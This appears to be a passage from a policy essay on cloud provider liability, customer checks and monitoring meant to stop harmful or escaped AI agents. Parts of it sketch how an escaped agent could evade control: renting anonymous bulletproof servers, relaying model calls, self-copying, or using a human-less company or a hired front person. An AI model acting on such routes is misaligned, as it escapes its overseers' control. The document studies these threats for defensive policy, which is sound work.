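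Cheap servers don't meet the third condition, because the operator can move the agent to another company. Large chip clusters and the most capable models come closer to meeting it.

Whether a cloud provider can afford to detect misconduct depends on the role the law assigns it. Kraakman distinguished three roles: whistleblowers report misconduct, bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones know a client well enough to supervise it. A cloud provider can act as a bouncer by checking names, owners and payment details, and as a whistleblower by reporting misconduct it happens to notice. It cannot chaperone an agent on a server it cannot see into, though a company that runs the whole agent for its customers could.

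*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to establish. By that standard, the case for liability is good for providers of large chip clusters, reasonable for providers of model endpoints, and poor for companies that rent out $6 servers, unless someone tells them which server to stop.

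### What the provider earns and risks

A small model shows how a penalty affects the provider's decision. Suppose a customer brings the provider a margin of *m* dollars a year and causes serious harm with probability *q*, in which case the provider pays a penalty *S*. A provider that runs no checks will serve the customer only if

m > q × S

*S* is the penalty the provider expects to pay for each harmful customer, after allowing for the chance that nobody traces the harm. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) gives the standard correction of dividing the intended penalty by the probability of detection. If the authorities trace only one case in ten, an *S* of $500,000 requires a fine of $5 million.

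With a margin of $200, a 0.1 per cent chance of harm and an *S* of $500,000, the expected penalty is $500 and the provider refuses the customer. Now suppose it can buy a check that costs *c* = $20, catches a share *d* = 90 per cent of harmful customers and wrongly refuses a share *f* = 2 per cent of harmless ones. Its expected profit becomes

(1 − q)(1 − f)m + q(1 − d)(m − S) − c

The first term, $195.80, is the margin from harmless customers who pass the check. The second, $49.98, is the cost of harmful customers who also pass. Subtracting that cost and the $20 for the check leaves about $126, so the provider checks each customer and serves those who pass.

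The same penalty has very different effects on smaller and larger customers:

| Yearly margin | Profit without a check | Profit with the check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$450 | −$21 | Refuse |
| $200 | −$300 | $126 | Check, then serve |
| $50 million | $49,999,500 | $48,955,930 | Serve without a check |

The provider refuses any customer whose margin is less than about $71 a year. A $6-a-month server earns $72 a year before costs, so at these values the provider would have to refuse the wholesaler or raise its price, even though a check is available. Above a margin of about $20,600 a year, the provider stops checking, because the 2 per cent risk of turning away a good customer costs more than the check saves.

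The expected penalty for the $50 million customer is still only $500. The provider could afford a far more careful check, but it has no financial reason to buy one because the result would not change its decision. Even if it knew the customer was harmful, it would keep $49.5 million after paying the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make the provider give up that customer.

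Laws that cap fines at a share of turnover partly deal with this. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, which is $6 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion. A fine that large would make even the crude check worth its cost. But the regulator would have to be willing to impose it. The model also leaves out bad publicity and the risk of prison for managers, which can deter a company when a fine does not.

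### Why a provider refuses too many customers

A provider counts its own profit when deciding whether to host an agent, but not what the server is worth to the customer. If the invoice agent saves the wholesaler $5,000 a year and the expected harm is $500, society gains from letting it run. But a provider that earns $200 from hosting the agent and has to pay the whole $500 will still refuse to host it.

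Hamdani worked through the same problem for a web host. Each photograph on a website is worth 200 to the site's owner, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringement costs 1,000 in damages. One filter removes half of the infringing photographs. A second removes 60 per cent of them but also a tenth of the legal ones. Both cost 20 per photograph. An owner who hosts the site and pays the damages picks the first filter, which yields 120 per photograph against 110 for the second. A hosting company on a fixed fee loses nothing when a legal photograph is removed, so it picks the second, which cuts its bill for filtering and damages from 70 to 60 per photograph.

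Unlike that host, a cloud provider loses profit whenever it turns a customer away. That gives it some reason to be careful about refusing customers, but only up to the amount of the lost profit.

Lower penalties would help keep providers from turning away agents that are worth hosting. Spier and Van Loo suggest charging a platform for the harm minus the benefit to other people. In their example, hosting some content earns the platform 30, benefits users by 15 and causes harm of 40. The content is worth hosting because the total benefit is 45, but a platform that must pay 40 in damages will remove it. Subtracting the users' benefit lowers the payment to 25, so the platform keeps the content. This is sound in theory, but a regulator has no practical way to find out what each customer's agent is worth.

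Customers could also pay the provider to accept the risk. Hamdani doubts that this works well, because customers cannot easily see how strictly a provider monitors them, and a provider that promises to monitor less weakens its defence in any later lawsuit. A general price rise could also drive away honest customers faster than harmful ones. Spier and Van Loo describe an analysis of gun makers' liability in which higher prices drive away hunters faster than criminals, who will pay more. If higher server prices drove away enough honest customers to double the share of harmful ones to 0.2 per cent, the smallest margin that makes a customer worth serving would rise from $71 to about $123, which would drive away even more honest customers.

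### Four ways to write the rule

The form of the rule matters as much as the size of the penalty. The table compares four designs.

| Rule | Over-blocking | Monitoring | Record keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | High for customers with small margins | As much as saves the provider money | Weak, since records can help victims trace harm to the provider |
| Negligence with a safe harbour | Moderate | Up to the required standard | Strong, since records prove compliance |
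| Liability on actual knowledge | Low before a complaint, high after one | Very little | Weak unless the law requires it |
| Duty to report | Low | Depends on whether the duty covers what the provider should have noticed | Strong for reported customers |

Under strict liability, the provider pays whenever a customer causes harm, no matter how careful the provider was. Courts need not decide which checks were reasonable, and the choice of checks is left to the provider, which knows its own business best. Spier and Van Loo expect more lawsuits than under negligence, but simpler ones. Economists also favour strict liability because it makes a harmful business shrink. Hamdani rejects that argument for companies that only provide a service to the wrongdoer, because the aim is to stop misconduct, not to reduce hosting. That seems right for ordinary servers, because nearly all of the lost business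 would be harmless.

Under negligence with a safe harbour, the provider is liable only if it skipped the required checks. If the $20 check is the standard, the provider no longer pays for harm caused by customers the check misses, and the smallest margin that makes a customer worth serving falls from $71 to about $20. Many buyers of cheap servers would get their service back. But the provider would do no more than the standard requires. If a further $5 check would catch half of the remaining harmful customers and save $25 in expected harm, a strictly liable provider would run it, but one protected by the safe harbour would not.

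*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting AI developers from tort claims over users' misuse, either completely or through a presumption that a claimant can rebut. A cloud provider with only the presumption, a weaker safe harbour, would still have some reason to fix an obvious gap in its checks. Courts or a regulator also need to update the standard for protection regularly, because fraudsters learn what the official check covers.

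A rule that holds providers liable only for what they actually know rewards them for not checking. In the model, a provider that checks nobody earns the full $200, while one that buys the check earns about $176 and is no safer from penalties. Early American case law went further and exposed companies to stricter liability if they screened content. Zittrain recounts that in 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and cleared it of liability for a user's defamation. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it screened its message boards. Congress overturned that result a year later. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts now do not lose their safe harbour merely because they investigate voluntarily, but what they find can still count as knowledge.

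Once someone complains, the provider has the opposite incentive. With a $200 margin and a $500,000 penalty, it should cut the customer off if the complaint has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being true. A competitor could therefore take the wholesaler's agent offline with a fairly weak accusation. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a model by Grimmelmann and the economist Pengfei Zhang in which a platform can also pay to find out whether an item is harmful. If the complaint is as likely to be true as false, finding out is worth at most $100 to the cloud provider, which would not pay for much of an engineer's time.

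A duty to report lets the provider keep the customer while an authority decides what to do, so the provider has less reason to over-block, but it risks producing too many reports. If a report costs $5 and failing to report a harmful customer costs $10,000, the provider should report anyone with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful. The average customer in the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the provider would report everybody. A workable law would have to require specific grounds for suspicion and have an authority that reads the reports quickly.

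Any of these rules could also include a penalty for wrongful refusal. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar penalty for websites where users have accounts, which would have to log their reasons for refusing a user's certified agent and would be liable for arbitrary exclusion. If a wrongly refused wholesaler could claim $5,000 from a cloud provider, a check with a 2 per cent error rate would cost the provider about $100 per harmless customer, giving the provider good reason to find a more accurate check. American law has tended the other way. Hamdani noted in 2002 that it gave internet companies effective immunity when they removed suspect material.

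### Where refused customers go

So far the model has counted every refused customer as stopped. Suppose a provider with a million customers uses the $20 check. It refuses 900 of the 1,000 harmful customers and about 20,000 harmless ones, or 22 harmless customers for each harmful one. If four-fifths of the refused harmful customers find another host, the check stops only 180 of them, and the provider refuses about 111 harmless customers for each harmful one stopped. Many of the harmless customers will also find another host, so they lose less than these figures suggest.

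Providers not covered by the rule avoid the cost of checks and penalties, and they can charge more to customers that covered providers refuse. A company that rents out servers in a country without the rule may keep fewer records, ignore foreign court orders, and even advertise that it asks customers no questions.

Displacement also makes a rule look more successful than it is. Providers that apply the checks will report fewer harmful customers, and a regulator who looks only at their figures will see an improvement even if the same agents are running elsewhere. A provider may also tighten its checks just enough to send fraudsters to a competitor, which benefits the provider without helping the victims.

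Still, displacement is rarely complete. Moving interrupts an attack, and an escaped agent would have to open a new account each time it moved. An agreement among a few countries could cover most large chip clusters, but it would do much less to limit the use of cheap servers.

### Who can afford the checks

The $20 check does not include the cost of setting up a system to run it. Suppose staff, software and audits cost $2 million a year regardless of the number of customers. A provider with a million customers would spend $2 per customer, but one with 10,000 would spend $200, which would use up its whole margin. At the earlier profit of $126 per customer, a provider needs about 16,000 customers to cover the fixed cost.

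A large provider may welcome a duty that costs it money, because the duty costs its small rivals more per customer. Some of those rivals will close or sell, and their customers will need a new host. Critics have suspected Microsoft of this motive in making its proposal. The incentive is real, but it does not show that a particular duty is bad.

Spier and Van Loo dispute the general claim that liability favours big companies. They cite a study of American industries from 1967 to 1980, which found that rising liability risk led to roughly 20 per cent more small corporations. But hazardous work may have moved to small companies because they can go bankrupt and so never pay more than they own. In the model, a host with $20,000 in assets faces an expected penalty of at most $20 per customer, and would serve everyone without checks. Liability after the event can therefore favour small, poorly funded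 providers, while a duty to run expensive checks in advance favours large ones. Requiring insurance would make a small host take the penalty seriously, but the premium would add to its costs.

Shared tools can reduce the fixed cost. If a hundred hosts with 10,000 customers each shared the $2 million system, it would cost them $2 per customer, the same as the large provider pays. But the hosts would also share its mistakes, so a wholesaler that the system wrongly flagged might be unable to find a host, and a fraudster who learned to get past it could do so at every host. The system would therefore need a quick appeals process and some variation between hosts.

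Lawmakers can also exempt providers below a certain size. This protects small providers, but fraudsters can then seek them out. A better threshold would exempt small providers from costly duties, such as audits and a dedicated checking department, but still require them to keep basic payment records and shut down a server when an authority identifies it.

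## What earlier duties on web hosts and banks did

The theory predicts that providers facing a penalty will drop many lawful customers, and that many harmful customers will find another host. Nobody has measured this for hosts of autonomous agents. But American law has pressed web hosts to act on copyright complaints since 1998, and banks have had to check their customers for longer. Researchers have studied both, and security companies have tracked what happened when governments acted against hosts that deliberately serve criminals.

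### One email against a lawful page

Ahlert, Marsden and Yung tested how carefully web hosts read complaints, and reported the results in *How ‘Liberty’ Disappeared from Cyberspace* (2004). In 2003 they posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, on a page at one British and one American host. They wrote to both hosts from a free Hotmail address on behalf of a made-up "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation", claiming that the page infringed its copyright. The British host removed the page within a day. The American host asked for the formal declarations that US copyright law requires, some of them under penalty of perjury, and the researchers did not pursue the complaint.

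Two hosts are too few to compare two legal systems, and the American host might also have removed the page if the researchers had been willing to lie. Nas (2004), in *ISP Notice & take down*, reports a larger test by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, which posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli on pages at ten providers. The date was in the opening line, and a public-domain notice was at the bottom. A few weeks later, the group complained to the providers from a Hotmail address, posing as a "legal advisor" for an invented society.

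Seven of the ten providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Of the three that left it up, XS4ALL had read the page and noticed the dates, UPC distrusted the complainant's Hotmail address, and Freeler never dealt with the complaint. Formal procedure helped less than one might expect. Two providers sent the complainant a questionnaire, which came back with a false address, the telephone number of Rotterdam's city hall and no new argument. Both then told their customer to take the page down within 48 hours. Another company, iFast, gave the complainant its customer's address, year of birth and telephone number without being asked.

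The test's invented customer never replied when a provider asked for his side, which made removal more likely. A real wholesaler would probably reply if the host gave it more than three hours. Nas proposed a minimum of three working days to reply and a penalty for hosts that remove lawful material.

A cloud provider that received a complaint about the wholesaler's invoice agent would have less evidence to judge it by than these hosts had. Anyone who opened the Multatuli page could see that the complaint was baseless, but the provider normally cannot read the agent's instructions or the invoices it handles. Some complaints about agents are still easier to check than a copyright claim. A hospital under attack can give the server's network address and the times of the attack, and the provider can check its traffic records to see whether that server contacted the hospital then. A law could require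 complainants to supply such details, though they would help much less with fraud, where the traffic may look like ordinary email.

The EU's Digital Services Act has since added some protection for customers. A host must give its reasons when it removes a customer's material or closes the account. Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also hear appeals, suspend people who keep sending baseless complaints, and file their reasons in a public database. Those extra duties do not apply to a company that only rents out servers, so the wholesaler would get an explanation but no internal appeal.

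The database holds billions of entries, nearly all of which cite a platform's own terms rather than the law. Researchers can use it to count removals but not to tell how many were mistaken, because each entry gives only the platform's account. Nobody appears to have repeated the Dutch test on cloud providers since the Act took effect, though it would be cheap to do.

### Complaints by the million

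Bits of Freedom wrote its complaints by hand, while *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined what happened once copyright owners used software to write theirs. Under the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host is protected from liability for a customer's infringement if it removes the material promptly after a proper notice. If the customer sends a counter-notice, the host puts the material back after ten to fourteen business days.

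The researchers surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. With law students, they also hand-checked a random sample of more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months. Nearly 30 per cent of the sampled requests were questionable. In about one in 25, the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which implies roughly 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Others did not identify the work clearly, overlooked a possible fair use defence, or concerned websites that had already shut down. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used a counter-notice.

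*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* examined a second sample of takedown requests, these about Google's image search, most of which came from individuals and small businesses rather than from software. Seventy per cent raised serious questions about their validity. One person had sent more than half of the requests, but 36.8 per cent of the rest were also questionable.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* fairly objects that the sampled notices went mostly to Google, so the 30 per cent does not describe removal requests in general. Google helped pay for the research, as Urban and colleagues disclosed, but they write that it neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication. The 30 per cent also refers to requests, and the researchers did not measure how many lawful pages disappeared as a result. The Dutch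 test did measure removals, but at only ten providers. Neither figure is a usable estimate of how many lawful agents a cloud provider would shut down.

The interviews are more useful for that purpose because they show how hosts adapted. Most services still received few notices and had people read them. Services that received hundreds of thousands or millions turned to software, and some did more than the law required by filtering uploads or letting trusted senders remove material directly. Small services feared that courts or customers would expect the same expensive systems from them. Urban and colleagues also blame the high damages in American copyright law for a "bias toward takedown", as the theory of over-blocking predicts.

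The same could happen to cloud providers. If a complaint about an agent put a provider at risk of a large penalty, companies would soon use software to send such complaints around the clock, and providers would need software to answer them.

The copyright systems depend on files staying the same. Once a host has judged a film, it can compute a digital fingerprint and recognise every later copy. An agent, however, may behave differently hours after passing a check because its operator has changed the instructions, the vendor has replaced the model, or the agent has read a web page containing hidden hostile instructions. A check when the account opens is therefore less useful, and the provider has to keep watching, which is difficult when it can see so little.

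Delay also does more harm when the host removes an agent than when it removes a photograph. A photograph restored after ten business days is as good as before, but if the wholesaler's agent is offline for ten days, its suppliers go unpaid. The American waiting period would be a poor model for agents, and Urban and colleagues recommend dropping it even for copyright.

### What bank checks cost and what they catch

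Web hosts mostly wait for complaints, but banks must actively look for suspicious activity. A bank must run know-your-customer checks, judge how risky each customer is, and monitor the account. If a payment appears to involve criminal money, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to a government unit. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the standards for these duties and grades countries on them. It has no legal power over countries, but those it places on its "grey list" can lose foreign investment and banking connections.

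Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) is a well-known critique of this system. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his main figures, which are that the authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money, or 0.1 per cent, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or more than $100 for every dollar intercepted. Pol warned that the data were too poor for definitive findings.

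*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites estimates that authorities intercept or seize 0.1 to 1.1 per cent of illicit money, and that the direct costs are $200 billion to $400 billion a year. Even 1.1 per cent of the $3.1 trillion it cites for 2023 would be about $34 billion, so the costs would be about six to twelve times the amount intercepted or seized.

*AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the money blog Moneyness, argues that seizures are the wrong measure because the checks force criminals into costly detours, which work like a tax on crime. This is a good point, since a lock can be useful without catching any burglars. But the effect would have to be large to justify the cost of the rules. If each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, rules that cost $300 billion a year are worth it only if criminals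 would earn about a tenth more without them.

Fracassi and colleagues tested whether the task force's evaluations affect crime. The task force evaluates each country about once every ten years, on a schedule set in advance, and countries make most of their improvements in the three years that follow. Because the timing has little to do with crime levels, the researchers could compare countries under evaluation with countries that were not. Those under evaluation detected 31 per cent more cases of money laundering, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not change measurably over the next four years. The researchers caution that crime figures are noisy and that better detection can hide a real fall in crime. A change of a tenth could easily go unnoticed in such data.

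Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the wider evidence and found no sign that laundering had declined or become more difficult or expensive, which counts directly against the tax argument. Reuter called the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", according to the University of Maryland's *Banks’ efforts to curb money laundering fail abysmally, says UMD criminologist*. The review did find one clear benefit from banks' reports. They often help American investigators build cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and others who launder large sums, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's summary of the review, *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

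Of the benefits, this is the one cloud providers could most easily reproduce. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of each payment but still misses most criminal money. A company that rents out a $6 server sees hours of use and traffic, so it would probably detect even less. But it can record who paid, with which card and from which network addresses, and investigators could use those records once they knew which server was used to cause the harm. A company that runs a model endpoint is more like a bank, because it sees the text going in and out.

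The type of report required also matters. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Forgotten History of Anti-Money Laundering Law* (2025) argues that reports of suspicious activity became the standard partly by accident, because the task force endorsed them at its first meetings over alternatives such as reporting all international transfers. The alternatives now look no less effective, at least for some purposes. A cloud provider rarely sees enough of an agent's work to judge whether it is suspicious, so a duty to report plain facts might suit it better. For example, the law could require a report whenever a new customer opens fifty servers within an hour and pays in cryptocurrency. Fraudsters would learn to stay below the threshold, but the provider would not have to guess and would have less reason to report everybody.

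### Customers whom banks would rather not have

Large penalties have not made banks reliably careful. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* reports that virtually every large American and West European bank has paid fines, often in the billions of dollars, for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, and that many of the violations involved the board of directors. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paid $4.3 billion. Such fines do not seem to hurt banks' share prices and may even raise them slightly. Investors may be relieved that the matter is over or think the business was worth the fine.

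Banks have been much firmer with customers who bring in little money. In 2013 Barclays gave notice to many of the money-transfer companies it served in Britain, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. The bank did not need evidence against each company, because the whole category was risky and earned it little. According to Global Anticorruption Blog, financial institutions also commonly cut ties with certain poor countries to reduce their risk, and South Sudan, which cannot meet the international standards, struggles to obtain finance from abroad.

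Fracassi and colleagues cite two studies that show wider effects. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found that stricter enforcement in Colombia reduced deposits by criminal entities, but banks then lent less to businesses with no connection to those entities. In the United States, Agca, Slutzky and Zeume found that strict rules shifted lending from smaller banks to larger ones, as one would expect if checks have a high fixed cost.

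A cloud provider could likewise refuse whole groups of customers, such as everyone from certain countries, everyone who pays with a prepaid card, or everyone who orders a server with an agent program already installed. This would be cheaper than checking each customer. A refused customer would usually lose less than one refused by a bank, since another server is easier to find than another bank account. That would no longer be true if most providers refused the same groups, as they might if they shared checking tools.

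### Hosts that want the customers others refuse

A bulletproof host is a company that rents servers to criminals and promises to ignore complaints and police requests. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes Virtualine, which offered hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities" and boasted on a hackers' forum of how many complaints it had ignored. Displacement does the most harm when refused customers move to such a host.

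Western governments imposed sanctions on several web hosts that served cybercriminals in 2025. The United States, the UK and Australia began in February with Zservers, a Russian host used by ransomware gangs. The UK also sanctioned Zservers' British front company and six employees, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). On 1 July the United States sanctioned Aeza Group of St Petersburg, and on 19 November the three countries acted together against Media Land, another host in the same city. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* explains that Americans must freeze any Aeza property they hold and may not do business with the company, and that foreigners who deal with it may face penalties too.

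The best-documented case is the EU's sanctioning of Stark Industries, a host registered in Britain, on 20 May 2025. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* used public information to trace the company's blocks of network addresses. Stark had moved most of its Russian blocks to a newly registered Russian company, UFO Hosting, on 13 April. On 8 May journalists reported on a leaked draft of the sanctions list. Nine days after the sanctions took effect, Stark's parent company announced that all its services now belonged to a new brand, THE.Hosting, run by a Dutch firm whose website presented it as a recruitment agency. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about such threats, judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" and thought the EU may have left a critical gap by not listing the parent company.

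Aeza responded in much the same way. Silent Push, another security company, found that on 20 July, less than three weeks after the American sanctions, Aeza's addresses began moving to a network run by a company called Hypercore. The network was ten days old and already held more than 2,100 addresses. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the United States and the UK sanctioned Hypercore in November as a front for Aeza. Aurologic, a German company that connects smaller hosts to the rest of the internet, continued to serve sanctioned networks, according to a later report by Recorded Future (2025).

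In these cases the customers may hardly have noticed, because the host changed its name and took them along. But the measurements cover network addresses, so they do not show whether some customers left or paid more. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) offers better evidence on customers. It measured visits to websites that sell attacks that overwhelm other people's sites with traffic, before and after police seized the sellers' domain names in two waves. The first wave cut visits to the seized domains from 20,000–25,000 a day to about 2,500 within two weeks. Some of the sellers reopened under new names, and those sites soon drew about 5,000 visits a day, a fifth to a quarter of the original traffic. The second wave cut traffic to the reopened sites by 70 per cent, but it recovered within two weeks.

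So most visitors did not follow the sellers to their new names, although some may have gone to services the police had not touched. Many buyers of such attacks are probably casual customers who give up easily. A gang that lives off ransomware has more reason to find a new host, and later evidence suggests that hosts for such gangs remain easy to find. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that the old leading companies have declined and newcomers have replaced them in a more fragmented market. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that Virtualine alone took almost a fifth of the illicit payments researchers had traced to such hosts in 2026. American officials seized its domain in October. Seizing a domain stops a host from selling through that site, but servers customers have already rented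 can keep running.

An agent's control program would run as well on a bulletproof server as anywhere else. Such a host might be the easiest place for an escaped agent to rent a server, because nobody there would ask for a name. Strict checks at ordinary cloud providers would therefore push some of the most dangerous agents towards companies that have already kept operating despite sanctions.

But an agent needs a model as well as a server, which gives defenders a way to stop it that they do not have with ransomware. If its control program calls a commercial model, the company serving the model can see which network the call comes from and refuse calls from known criminal hosts. The company would have to keep its list of hosts current, as Aeza's move to Hypercore shows, though Silent Push's system detected that move on the day it began. The operator could also relay the calls through a server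 rented from a respectable provider, but that provider could then identify the customer and cut it off. Neither measure would stop an operator who runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

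## How a cloud provider can check customers, watch use and stop an agent

A company that serves models can refuse calls from criminal networks. Ordinary cloud providers have other ways to deal with agents, which Heim and colleagues sorted into four roles in 2024. As a securer, a provider protects its machines and networks, and the customers' models on them, from theft and sabotage. As a record keeper, it stores information, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it checks whether what its customers say is true. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws service.

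Record keeping takes much less work than verification, because the provider only has to file whatever name the customer types in, not check it. One of Heim and colleagues' examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, which is close to the case of an escaped agent.

Little of this has become law. The American customer-identification rule still appears to be a proposal, and the chip rule of November 2026 covers only the largest users of AI chips. Otherwise, providers secure their machines and keep records because their business needs it, and they check and remove customers under their own rules.

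### Checking who the customer is

The most detailed plan for customer checks comes from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, who borrowed the procedure from banks. A provider that applied it to the wholesaler would take these steps:

1. Collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors.
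2. Identify its key staff and beneficial owners, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity-document numbers.
3. Check these details against government registers at home and abroad.
4. Ask what the computing power is for and, if the customer will rent it on to others, who they are.
5. Look for warning signs, such as a name on a sanctions list, money of unclear origin or an unusually large request, and report serious cases to the government.
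6. Watch for changes, such as a jump in use or a pattern that does not fit the stated purpose, and reassess the customer.
7. Keep records of customers it accepts and refuses.

Most providers rely on payment details to identify customers. Amazon Web Services asks a new customer for a card and a telephone number. The card links the account to someone a bank has already identified, but this link fails if the customer uses a stolen card, a prepaid card or cryptocurrency.

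Finding a customer's owners is harder. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If five partners each own a fifth of the wholesaler, none reaches 25 per cent, and the provider has to work out who controls it. Egan and Heim pointed to an American register of company owners that was due to open in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025, so it offers less help than it might have.

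The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains that each American provider would have to certify every year how it verifies customers, how customers must notify it of new owners and how it repeats the checks. It would also have to collect and report the same information for each of its foreign resellers, so a provider with 200 of them would have to do this 200 times a year. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal did not take into account who in the market has access to customer information. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that Commerce believed many providers and resellers already collect the required information. Both could be right, since a company may well hold a customer's card details without knowing who owns the customer.

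Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because their checks would apply only to customers with enough computing power to train a leading model. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and even a $10,000 check would add only 0.02% to that. A check would add proportionally far more to the cost of hosting a typical agent. The $20 check from the earlier example would cost more than three months' rent on the wholesaler's server.

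A provider can save money by running stricter checks only when a customer wants more computing power. It might accept a card and a telephone number for the first server, require an identity document for the twentieth, and look into beneficial owners when someone orders a thousand AI chips. It could also base the checks on what a server can do to other people. Amazon Web Services already blocks new servers from sending email directly until the customer asks it to lift the block. That suits agents better than a threshold of computing power, because a fraudster who wanted to send a thousand forged invoices would have to give a reason first. The fraudster could use a separate email service instead, but that company has its own checks. Lawmakers would need to describe such tiers clearly. The i2Coalition complained that the 2024 proposal did not say enough about what a "risk-based" programme must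 contain.

Determined customers can get around all of these checks. A critic quoted in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* expected foreign customers to set up American front companies and hide their location with virtual private networks (VPNs). Forging an identity has also become cheaper. Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal said that North Korean groups were using AI to fabricate identities at very low cost, according to ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026). Other customers will pay a real person to open the account.

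An escaped agent might use a company instead of a person. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that an AI system could seek computing power for itself, and suggested that providers check that their customers are legitimate legal entities. That check may not be enough. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law allows a limited liability company to operate without any human members. A provider that checked only the company's registration would accept such a customer, while one that insisted on finding a human in control should refuse it, unless the agent had hired someone to pose as that person.

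India has tried a broad version of these checks. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers and companies that rent out small virtual servers to record customers' verified names, addresses and reasons for renting, and to keep those records for five years after a customer leaves. The order also covered VPN companies, and several large ones removed their servers from India and served Indian customers from machines abroad. Such duties may also achieve little until regulators enforce them. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators failed to enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

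Under a policy effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic may ask for a selfie and a passport or driving licence, but only from a small number of users whose accounts it has flagged without banning, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Providing ID gives these users a way to appeal. If a provider with a million customers flagged one in a hundred, checks at $20 each would cost it $200,000, compared with $20 million for checking everyone. But a fraudster who isn't flagged remains anonymous. Users have also criticised how long Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, keeps their data.

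### Watching use without reading data

After a customer has opened an account, the provider can watch how much it uses. Most proposals measure this in computing power, which providers can work out from their billing records. President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the rate in the earlier example of eight AI chips, a customer would reach it as follows:

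10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 6,900 hours ≈ 289 days

Heim and colleagues give a different example of 60,000 chips running for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. The total differs because their example implies that the chips work at a lower speed. Very few customers would reach either figure, and a provider could hardly overlook them.

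If the small server's processor managed 10¹¹ operations a second, an agent's control program would need about 32 million years to reach the threshold. The agent's use of the model would also fall far short. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. If the wholesaler's agent processes a million tokens a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters, it uses 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a day and would reach the threshold in about 1.4 million years.

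Providers can also try to infer what kind of work a machine is doing. Training a large model is distinctive because thousands of chips run at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data mainly with one another. Heim and colleagues describe research on more than 3,000 jobs in which software learned to identify ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, based on technical measurements of the chips. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where customers use more varied equipment and may disguise their work.

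Even 95 per cent accuracy would be too low for finding harmful agents. If 1,000 of a million customers were harmful, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would flag 950 of them, along with about 50,000 harmless customers. The real error rate would probably be higher, because a control program has no such distinctive pattern.

Behaviour that affects other people is easier to spot. The table lists some triggers that a provider could use without reading a customer's files.

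| Trigger | Why an agent might set it off | Who else might |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of new servers soon after the account opens | It is copying itself or expanding an attack | A shop preparing for a sale |
| Connections to thousands of unfamiliar addresses an hour | It is searching for weak systems | A search engine or security researcher |
| A copy of the whole disk sent to another host | It is moving or making a backup of itself | A customer changing provider |
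| Months of growing use with no sign-in by a person | Its operator has lost control or interest | A well-run automatic service |
| Complaints from several unconnected victims | It is defrauding or attacking people | The target of a false campaign |

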